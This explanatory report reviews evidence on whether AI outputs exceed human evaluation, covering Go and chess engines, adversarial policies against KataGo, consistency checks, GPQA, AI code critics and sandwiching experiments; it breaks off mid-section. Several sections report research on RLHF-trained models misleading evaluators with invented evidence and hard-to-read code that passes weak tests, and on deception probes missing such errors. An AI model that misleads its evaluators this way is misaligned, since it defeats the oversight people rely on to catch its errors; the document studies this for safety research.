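# Evidence that AI outputs already exceed human evaluation, and what it means for committing to a threshold in advance

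## What it means for an AI output to be beyond human evaluation

In human evaluation, people decide whether an AI system's output is good enough to accept. The output may be an answer, a program, a mathematical proof or a long piece of work by an AI agent, a system that takes many steps on its own. During training, developers use people's ratings to shape the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method, people rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the main model until its outputs receive high predicted ratings. After training, people approve or reject what the model produces, as when a software engineer reads a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) and decides whether to merge it.

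Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement". The EU AI Act also relies on human judgement, since it requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. If people cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, training rewards whatever looks good to them, and reviewers approve flawed work.

The evaluator is the person or group who decides whether to accept an output. Ground truth is a way of knowing whether the output is right without relying on the evaluator's opinion, such as an answer key or the final score of a game. An evaluator judges a program by inspection when they read it and decide from the text whether it works, and by result when they run it and see what happens. In aided evaluation, the evaluator gets help from AI critics (models that point out possible flaws), software tests,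 or proof checkers (programs that verify a mathematical argument step by step).

AI outputs of a given kind are beyond human evaluation when specified evaluators, with stated time and tools, accept flawed outputs about as often as sound ones. The phrase means little unless the evaluators and conditions are specified, because an expert with a week may easily evaluate a program that a student with ten minutes cannot.

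Some fields depend more than others on people inspecting the output. Carlsmith, a philosopher and AI researcher, separates work that people can score with a single number, work they can check by experiment or mathematical proof, and conceptual work, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it. Philosophy, forecasting and some AI safety research are conceptual work in this sense. Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, for instance by studying how a model behaves on easier tasks where people can check its work. This can give people reason to trust an output that nobody can judge directly, if the good behavior carries over to the harder task.

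### Why evaluators fail

Evaluators fail for four different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An evaluator may lack the knowledge to judge an output. A reader with no medical training cannot tell a sound treatment plan from a dangerous one, even if the plan is short. Lack of knowledge can also lead evaluators to reject good outputs. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines a medical AI whose treatments work better than the ones doctors recommend, but which doctors would advise against. A test that used the doctors' opinion as its standard would give the system a lower score. A better-qualified evaluator solves this problem, as long as one exists.

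AI output may be beyond human evaluation because there is too much of it to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They expect the volume to overwhelm reviewers long before any single output exceeds what an expert could understand. In this case, reviewers could judge each item but never get to it, or spend only half a minute on it. More reviewers would help, as would carefully reading a random sample.

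The work may be too long to follow. An agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps on a task, contains its reasoning text, its calls to software tools and the results. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a supervisor has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and what each next action might set off. The relevant details are spread across components that change or disappear during the run, and it may be impossible to find out even why the agent changed course. People cope by assuming the agent will follow its stated plan, or by approving one request after another until they stop reading them. Splitting the work among more reviewers helps less here than when the problem is the number of outputs, because the flaw may lie in how step 40 relates to step 900.

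Finally, an output may be persuasive but wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces such outputs. They gave people three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages, and ten minutes to judge each of its solutions to programming problems. Evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The share of outputs they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, depending on the setup, while the share that were correct barely changed. In one of the question-answering setups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. In programming, the share of wrong solutions they accepted rose by 18 points.

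The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read but still passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a careful expert would judge a 2026 system. But any developer who trains a model on people's approval also rewards it for errors that people do not notice. Adding reviewers is a weak defense because the same argument may fool all of them.

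### Measuring the failure

The basic measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of flawed outputs that evaluators accept. It has to be reported with the acceptance rate for sound outputs, because an evaluator who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero without distinguishing sound outputs from flawed ones.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them are flawed. Reviewers accept 40% of the flawed ones and 90% of the sound ones. They therefore let through 80 of the 200 flawed outputs and 8,820 of the 9,800 sound ones. Of the 8,900 accepted outputs, 80 are flawed, which is 0.9%. Review has cut the share of flawed work by a little more than half, at the price of throwing away 980 sound outputs. In general, if *b* is the share of outputs that are flawed, *f* the false acceptance rate and *s* the acceptance rate for sound outputs, then

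share of accepted outputs that are flawed = *bf* / (*bf* + (1 − *b*)*s*).

If reviewers instead accept 90% of both flawed and sound work, *f* equals *s*, the two cancel, and the flawed share of accepted work is *b*, or 2%, the same as before review. Approval then gives no information about whether the work is flawed. "Beyond human evaluation" describes this limiting case.

The 0.9% figure is low mostly because the AI system was already right 98% of the time before review. If the same reviewers checked a system whose outputs were flawed 30% of the time, 16% of the outputs they accepted would be flawed. A developer who looks only at how rarely accepted work fails can easily credit the reviewers with the model's good record, and will discover the mistake when the model gets worse or someone uses it on harder tasks.

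Overall accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people, some unaided and some with AI help, on 3,957 items with reliable reference answers. In one form of help, the AI split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Committees of three raters were right 62.5% of the time unaided and 64.5% of the time with this help. But on the items that Google's Gemini model got wrong when it answered alone, the committees' accuracy fell from 36% to 22%. The raters had become more accurate mainly where the model was already right. The design does not establish that the help caused the change, but the result shows why a claim about aided evaluation needs separate figures for flawed and sound outputs.

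### The need for an independent check

Computing a false acceptance rate requires knowing which accepted outputs were flawed, and the evaluators who accepted them do not know this. Evaluation failures can therefore be detected only where an independent check exists. Without one, a reviewer who catches nearly every flaw may leave the same list of approvals as a reviewer who catches none.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes this point by modeling an evaluator as sorting everything it encounters into classes whose members it cannot tell apart. Any verdict based on what the evaluator perceives must then be the same for every member of a class. If a sound proof and a flawed one fall in the same class, the evaluator accepts both or rejects both, and further thought cannot separate them unless it helps the evaluator perceive a difference. There is also no warning when this happens,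 because a pass from an evaluator whose classes are too coarse for the task looks just like a pass from an adequate one.

Researchers get around this by arranging the check in advance. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts score the outcome only at the end. An answer key can replace the experts, as it did in the paper's own trial. In a planted-error test, researchers instead put known flaws into outputs and count how many the evaluators catch.

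Each arrangement has a built-in limit. Sandwiching needs experts or an answer key more reliable than the model, so it stops working at about the point where it would be most useful. Planted errors include only those that somebody was able to think of. Much of what is treated as ground truth is itself human judgment made under better conditions. For example, the answer key in the question-answering half of Wen and colleagues' study came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. Such an experiment can show that hurried evaluators fail, but not that all human evaluators do.

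The evidence is also skewed by selection, because it comes from games, exam questions, formal proofs and software, where people can fall back on a check when inspection fails. Conceptual research and long-range policy advice have no such check and yield almost no direct evidence, so any conclusion about them has to be extrapolated. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes the same problem for methods meant to strengthen human evaluation, which are hard to verify because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for them.

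### From scalable oversight to a threshold commitment

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to judge unaided. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where people could evaluate the work well but doing so took too long to do often. In the paper's example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained this way may learn to sweep the mess under the rug, where the user could still find it by looking.

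By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the cost of human evaluation to people's ability to do it. Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and said that no system yet did so broadly. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* predicted that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Because RLHF depends on human supervision, the company concluded that its existing methods would not work for those systems. It proposed using AI to help evaluate AI, and building a roughly human-level automated researcher to work on the rest of the problem.

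In a threshold commitment, a developer states in advance the level at which human evaluation would stop working and what it will do on reaching that level. It might promise to stop accepting certain kinds of work on human approval alone, or to pause until it has a better check. The reason to commit early is that evaluators get no warning when their judgment starts to fail, so a developer that waits for them to notice is relying on the same judgment that is in doubt.

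Developers already make promises of this kind about dangerous capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards, explains how the company will detect when a model reaches them, and calls for mitigations to be prepared in advance. A threshold commitment would make the same kind of promise about the people who check AI outputs. Two recent proposals come close. *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least comprehension people must keep to oversee AI. Bodkin and colleagues propose having independent auditors question developers' staff about their work, much as in a thesis defense, and halting releases that depend on work nobody can explain. They reviewed existing proposals for pauses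 and found none that made continued development conditional on evidence of human understanding.

Both proposals define their threshold by comprehension, which overlaps with evaluation but isn't the same. An engineer can explain a code change fluently and still miss a bug in it, and a mathematician can rightly accept a theorem because a proof checker verified it, without having followed the proof.

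The main objection to committing to a threshold in advance is that AI has already passed it. If so, a promise to act on reaching it is either meaningless or requires action now. Those who hold this view can point to evidence from as early as 2016, when expert commentators thought a strong move by the Go program AlphaGo was a mistake. But Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the 2023 statement and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models "aren't really superhuman yet", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Both positions can be right, since a system may exceed its evaluators' ability to judge one kind of output while they can still easily judge another.

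## Game moves judged against the result of play

The best-known cases of experts misjudging what a program did come from Go and chess. These cases are also easy to check, because people judge a move during the game and a few hours later the rules determine who won, whatever anyone thought of the move.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of it. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo stopped playing around a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone just beneath a lone stone of Lee's elsewhere. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators first thought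 the move was a mistake. He writes that about a hundred moves after move 37, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win the game, which it did.

Opinion then reversed. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commentated on the match in English, called the move creative and unique, and people still cite it as the standard example of machine knowledge that humans lacked.

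Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. That number measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was, and a terrible move could have the same odds. Google also gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence about the quality of move 37 than the move's fame suggests, because another 174 moves followed it. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game, thought Lee's answer to move 37 was exquisite and that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. The win shows that AlphaGo's moves together were good enough to beat Lee that day. To find out what any one move contributed, someone would have to play on from the same position many times, with and without it.

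Commentators also had trouble telling who was ahead. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* describes Redmond calling the first game "very close" near the end, while Hassabis, who knew that AlphaGo was winning, shook his head, and Lee then resigned. Hassabis (2016) reported at the time in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that an early move in the fifth game looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea, and that commentators went back and forth about who was leading until the finish.

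Part of the trouble was that AlphaGo maximized its probability of winning and ignored the margin. It would take a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Someone who judges a move by the territory it gains will see that choice as slack. Evaluators can misjudge an output simply because they apply a different standard from the one that decides the result.

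### Grandmasters against AlphaZero's choices

Live commentary is a poor experiment because the commentators have minutes to react and nobody records their judgments systematically. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful experiment in chess, described in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned ideas that the best human players lacked, and whether those players could learn them too.

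They looked for the ideas inside the program. AlphaZero's neural network converts each position into a long list of numbers. The program also searches ahead through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the numbers along the line AlphaZero chose, *z*⁺, with the numbers along a worse line that it had considered, *z*⁻. They then looked for a list of weights *v* that satisfied

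*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

while keeping the sum of the absolute weights as small as possible, which pushes most of them to zero. Such a *v* picks out something that the better line has more of all the way along. (For ideas about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) They called it a concept, and used it to find other positions where AlphaZero's preference followed the same pattern.

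The researchers searched for concepts only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of the network, which did not yet play the concept's moves, could learn it from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. The resulting puzzles were hard for people by design, so the grandmasters' scores do not estimate how often a grandmaster would disagree with AlphaZero in an ordinary game.

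Four players took part, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

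| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The last entry follows the 2023 version. The 2025 version prints 7 of 15 but reports an improvement of 6 points, which fits a total of 16. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice, once for solving and once for study, so each percentage is based on 12 to 16 answers. Together, the four players matched AlphaZero on 25% of the puzzles before studying and 46% after. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

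In one puzzle from the first round, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the center. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, so White seems to have taken two moves to do what the grandmaster did in one.

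The difference is that the black pawn now stands on h6, where it weakens the cover around Black's king. In one of the critical lines a few moves later, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White comes out better if the pawn is on h6 but has a losing position otherwise. A player who inspects the bishop move without seeing that far ahead has no reason to prefer it. After reading AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained that the pawn on h6 would serve as a hook for White's pawn advance.

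Schut and colleagues report that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another, though the paper gives no count. A player under time pressure may overlook the right move among many legal ones, but that doesn't explain all of these errors. In one puzzle AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board to a4. The grandmaster considered this and rejected it because Black could answer with a rook move that tried to hold on to extra material. AlphaZero allows the rook move, evaluates the rook as badly placed, and keeps pushing the pawn to break up Black's position. The grandmaster had found both the move and the reply but misjudged the resulting position, an error of evaluation that considering more moves would not have fixed.

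The researchers suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. In another puzzle that fits this explanation, the grandmaster chose a bishop sacrifice that leads to a draw, while AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move that kept White's advantage. The grandmaster later called the sacrifice "too emotional".

The study has serious limits as a measure of learning. It had no control group of grandmasters who studied ordinary strong lines, though the researchers ran that comparison when they taught the concepts to a neural network. The players also solved different puzzles before and after the teaching. Random assignment prevents a systematic bias in difficulty, but with a dozen puzzles per player, a few easy ones could produce much of the gain. Schut and colleagues also note that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves.

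A larger problem for the question of human evaluation is that the study treated AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer. This is usually reasonable, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but it isn't always fair. In one position that was a draw with best play, AlphaZero made a move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster pointed out that a human would keep the game complicated and hope for an error. Both moves draw against a perfect opponent, but the grandmaster's may well be better against a human.

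The players also never had to accept or reject a batch of sound and flawed moves from AlphaZero, so the study provides no false acceptance rate. Like move 37, it shows experts rejecting good moves. The best evidence on whether experts would also accept bad ones comes from Go.

### Superhuman programs that lose to a simple trick

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2023, far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but had no access to its weights.

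The first adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early and losing on a technicality of the scoring rules used in computer Go. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

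The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It wins only because KataGo makes a gross error that a much weaker player would avoid. Human experts learned its method well enough to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo is far stronger on average than the people who can see this mistake. So a program can be superhuman overall, with most of its moves perhaps beyond human evaluation, and still make blunders that a club player could point out.

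People understood the weakness only after a program had found it through a targeted search, though. They had not discovered it by reading KataGo's games, and it had not shown up in KataGo's results either, since a program can have an excellent record against ordinary opponents who never try the trick. Judging by result covers only the situations that came up. The core weakness survived in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, so knowing about the flaw was not enough to remove it.

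### Checking answers against each other

The adversary exposed bad moves by winning games. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to find errors without playing the game out or knowing the right answer. An evaluator who cannot tell whether either of two answers is correct may still see that they cannot both be correct. For example, a forecaster that gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament must give that team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

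In general, the evaluator needs a relation *P* between inputs that guarantees a relation *Q* between the correct outputs. A model *f* is consistent if, for all inputs,

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

One violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong.

Chess has several rules of this kind that an amateur can verify. If White and Black swap positions, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same. Rotating or reflecting the board should also leave the evaluation unchanged if there are no pawns and castling is not possible. If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected outcome. If an engine recommends a move as best, its evaluation should stay about the same after that move.

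Fluri and colleagues ran these checks on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They used 400,000 positions from a database of games for three of the checks, and 200,000 artificial positions without pawns for the check on rotations and reflections. Leela was consistent most of the time. Its scores differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the rotated or reflected positions, 0.2% of the recommended moves, 0.05% of the forced moves and 0.01% of the swapped positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

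Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that altered positions to make the inconsistency worse found up to nine times more failures than random sampling did. A low failure rate on typical positions, like KataGo's win rate, is thus a poor guide to what a deliberate search will find.

A violation proves that there is an error but doesn't show which answer is wrong. A person can settle the rook example by looking at the checkmate, but even a grandmaster may not be able to tell which of two clashing evaluations of a quiet position is wrong. A model can also pass the checks by being consistently wrong, as an engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. The checks' advantage is that they don't need a final score. The same paper applies them to forecasts and legal decisions, where they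 found that GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the suspect had committed more crimes.

### Asking for an explanation

Another remedy is to have an AI system explain the move in terms people can judge. The grandmasters got something like this from AlphaZero's lines, although they had to work out the ideas themselves. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested whether language models could put the ideas into words.

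The experiment used 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, preferred one move by a modest margin. A language model was given a few positions that could arise after the better move and a few that could arise after a weaker one, and had to find a feature present in the first group and absent from the second. It had to write the feature as a short program so that a computer could test it on positions the model had not seen. Some test positions were near misses, in which play began with the better move but the advantage was later thrown away. A feature's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

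With direct prompting, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored only 3.1% on average, and the best of eight models scored 17.3%. The models' explanations tended to rely on details of the particular board. One Fable 5 explanation required only that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of every example after the better move but also of every near miss. In BinProp, Press and Golubev's method, the model first proposes general features. The method keeps those that appear more often in winning positions than in losing ones across 200,000 positions, then picks the ones that fit the move in question. BinProp raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the highest of any model in the main comparison.

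The researchers also asked 15 titled players which of two explanations, one from each method, better explained why one side had the advantage. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Players chose the explanation with the higher test score in 61% of cases (confidence interval 50% to 72%). On questions where everyone agreed, the figure rose to 78%, but there were few such questions and the interval was wide (53% to 95%). So strong players have some ability to pick the explanation that holds up on new positions, but not much. The players were not rating the explanations as true or false, and chess explanations can reasonably appeal to different tastes. Still, these results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that an explanation will restore a person's ability to judge the move, because the person would also need a reliable way to judge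 the explanation.

A high score means that a feature correlates with good positions, but the engine may not have chosen the move because of that feature. Press and Golubev do not claim that it did.

### What the final score can settle

People rely on chess and Go engines without being able to judge most of their moves. They can do this because games end and the rules score them. A game takes hours at most, a loss harms nobody, and a program can play a thousand games where a person would play one. Even when people can't judge the moves by inspecting them, they can still use the results to judge at least which player is stronger.

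The result of a game works less well for judging a single move. As Fluri and colleagues point out, people can see who won but cannot determine the truth about each decision. In practice, they check with another engine. Schut and colleagues graded grandmasters' moves against AlphaZero's, and Press and Golubev used Stockfish to sort good positions from bad ones. The standard for judging a chess move is now a machine's evaluation, which people have good reason to accept because the machine has won so many games. An AI system that gives policy advice or proposes a research plan has no comparable record of wins, so people don't have that reason to trust a second system's approval of its work.

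## Experiments in which the right answer was known but hidden

Most AI outputs, unlike games, have no final score. To measure how well people judge these outputs, researchers choose questions whose answers they already know and hide those answers from the evaluators. They can then count how many flawed outputs the evaluators accepted and how many sound ones they rejected, which was not possible with move 37 or the AlphaZero puzzles.

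Experiments from before 2025 used models much weaker than today's. They still help show how evaluators go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often people would go wrong with a current model.

### Science questions that a web search won't answer

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a clever outsider could not simply look up the answers. In one example from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a chemist complains that "my compounds are on top of each other", and the correct answer is that the chemist most likely means the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists often separate compounds by letting them travel along a coated plate, and compounds of similar polarity travel about the same distance. Someone who has never used the technique could easily pick a wrong option,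 such as that the compounds are bonding to each other.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they recognized in retrospect. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access. Random guessing would get 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 39% when the benchmark came out.

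Models now answer nearly every question correctly on Diamond, a harder subset of 198 GPQA questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on Diamond because their scores are too close to tell them apart. A model that scores 96% misses seven or eight questions, few enough that mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them.

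The 96% and the specialists' 65%, which Artificial Analysis prints on the same page, come from different sets of questions. The 65% is for the full set of 448, whereas the 96% is for Diamond, which keeps only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Specialists therefore do well on Diamond by construction, so the comparison with outsiders is more informative. Models now answer almost all of these questions correctly, while most skilled outsiders failed even with a search engine and plenty of time.

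GPQA measures whether people can find an answer, not whether they can judge a model's answer. An outsider who could not have found the answer might still recognize a good argument for it, or might fall for a bad one. Even so, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) cited GPQA in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* as evidence that language models had already passed the point at which typical people can consistently evaluate their output without help. They expected models to pass that point for seasoned experts "soon" too. A threshold commitment would have to specify which of these groups it means. GPQA gives some reason to think that models have passed a threshold defined by educated outsiders, but it can't show that they have passed one defined by specialists, because specialists wrote the answer key.

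### Answers trained to win approval

Wen and colleagues tested evaluation directly in the experiment described earlier, by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. They recruited 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge answers about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words). Most were teachers, writers, editors and college students. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the model's programs, and they could run the code and write their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions, and participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

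The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward from a model of how people had judged similar answers and arguments, and the other using a reward from a model of general chatbot preferences. For programming, they first watched their student evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset.

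| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The readers were choosing between two answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time. With the first kind of training, the readers were wrong more often than that.

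After RLHF, 71% and 76% of the readers in the two setups and 90% of the programmers got worse at evaluating outputs, so the decline doesn't fit the explanation that a few people were gullible. Laziness doesn't fit either, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was actually correct. Those models improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the damage came from rewarding what people approve of instead of what is right, but rewarding what is right requires an answer key.

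In one pair of faulty programs, the original model put its mistake in a short separate function, where an evaluator could easily find it. The trained model instead wrote nested loops and long chains of conditions. Its program was more convincing and passed every test the evaluator wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the dataset's full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

Wen and colleagues also tried replacing the evaluators with a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it under certain conditions. Their probe did little better than chance on their own models. A probe that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that ordinary training makes persuasive.

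### AI critics and planted bugs

If people overlook errors, another model could point them out. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They took a median of about 50 minutes per review and were much less hurried than Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

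To create an answer key, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors had access to a critic model and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. Other reviewers then looked for the bugs and wrote critiques. Raters who knew the bug, but not who had written the critique, judged whether the reviewer had caught it. A separate set of programs contained natural errors that contractors had already found during ChatGPT's training.

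Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On the natural errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they didn't know particular software libraries, and lastly because the bugs were difficult. This is fairly hopeful, since longer reviews and better-qualified reviewers would fix most of the problem. The researchers also thought it was surely possible to find people who could beat the models.

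CriticGPT caught a serious flaw in a short program that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's full path began with those characters. The path of a folder called "/safedir-old" also begins with them, so the check would let an outsider read files that the programmer meant to protect. A reviewer who tries one permitted path and one plainly forbidden path will see the program behave correctly both times.

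In the aided condition, the contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting reviews covered the serious problems much better than the contractors' unaided reviews, but no better than CriticGPT's own critiques. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than unaided reviews. In these teams, the model found most of the problems and the person removed false alarms. This kind of aided evaluation therefore still depends on the person's ability to recognize a false alarm by inspection.

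McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. They still suggest that the original contractors missed many errors that people could see once the critic pointed them out.

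The code samples were short, and inserted bugs differ from the ones models make on their own. The researchers did not test whether training on aided reviews produces a better model, though producing one was the purpose of the work. They warned that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases into the training data.

### Help that did no better than trusting the model

Aided evaluators should do better than people who accept whatever the model answers. This test is harder than it sounds, because a person who blindly trusts a model that is right 75% of the time would score 75%.

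An early trial of sandwiching seemed to succeed. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a model while answering exam questions on many subjects and questions about long passages. On both tasks, people using the model did better than either people alone or the model alone. The participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped them. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) went back to the chat logs in *Confirmation bias*, they found that participants who got the exam questions right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who got them wrong (5.6). In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

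Longer conversations went worse, but they should have gone better if cross-examination exposed the model's errors. A simpler strategy would explain the result, in which people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose the model is right on 70 of 100 questions, and the person knows the answer to 20, including 6 that the model gets wrong. Together they score 76 without detecting any errors by questioning the model. Their advantage over the model disappears once a later model also answers those six correctly.

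The chat logs can't prove this explanation, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. The explanation also doesn't cover the reading questions, where people using the model still did better but the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. But it shows that a team can beat its members without any skill at evaluation.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, choosing subjects that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers.

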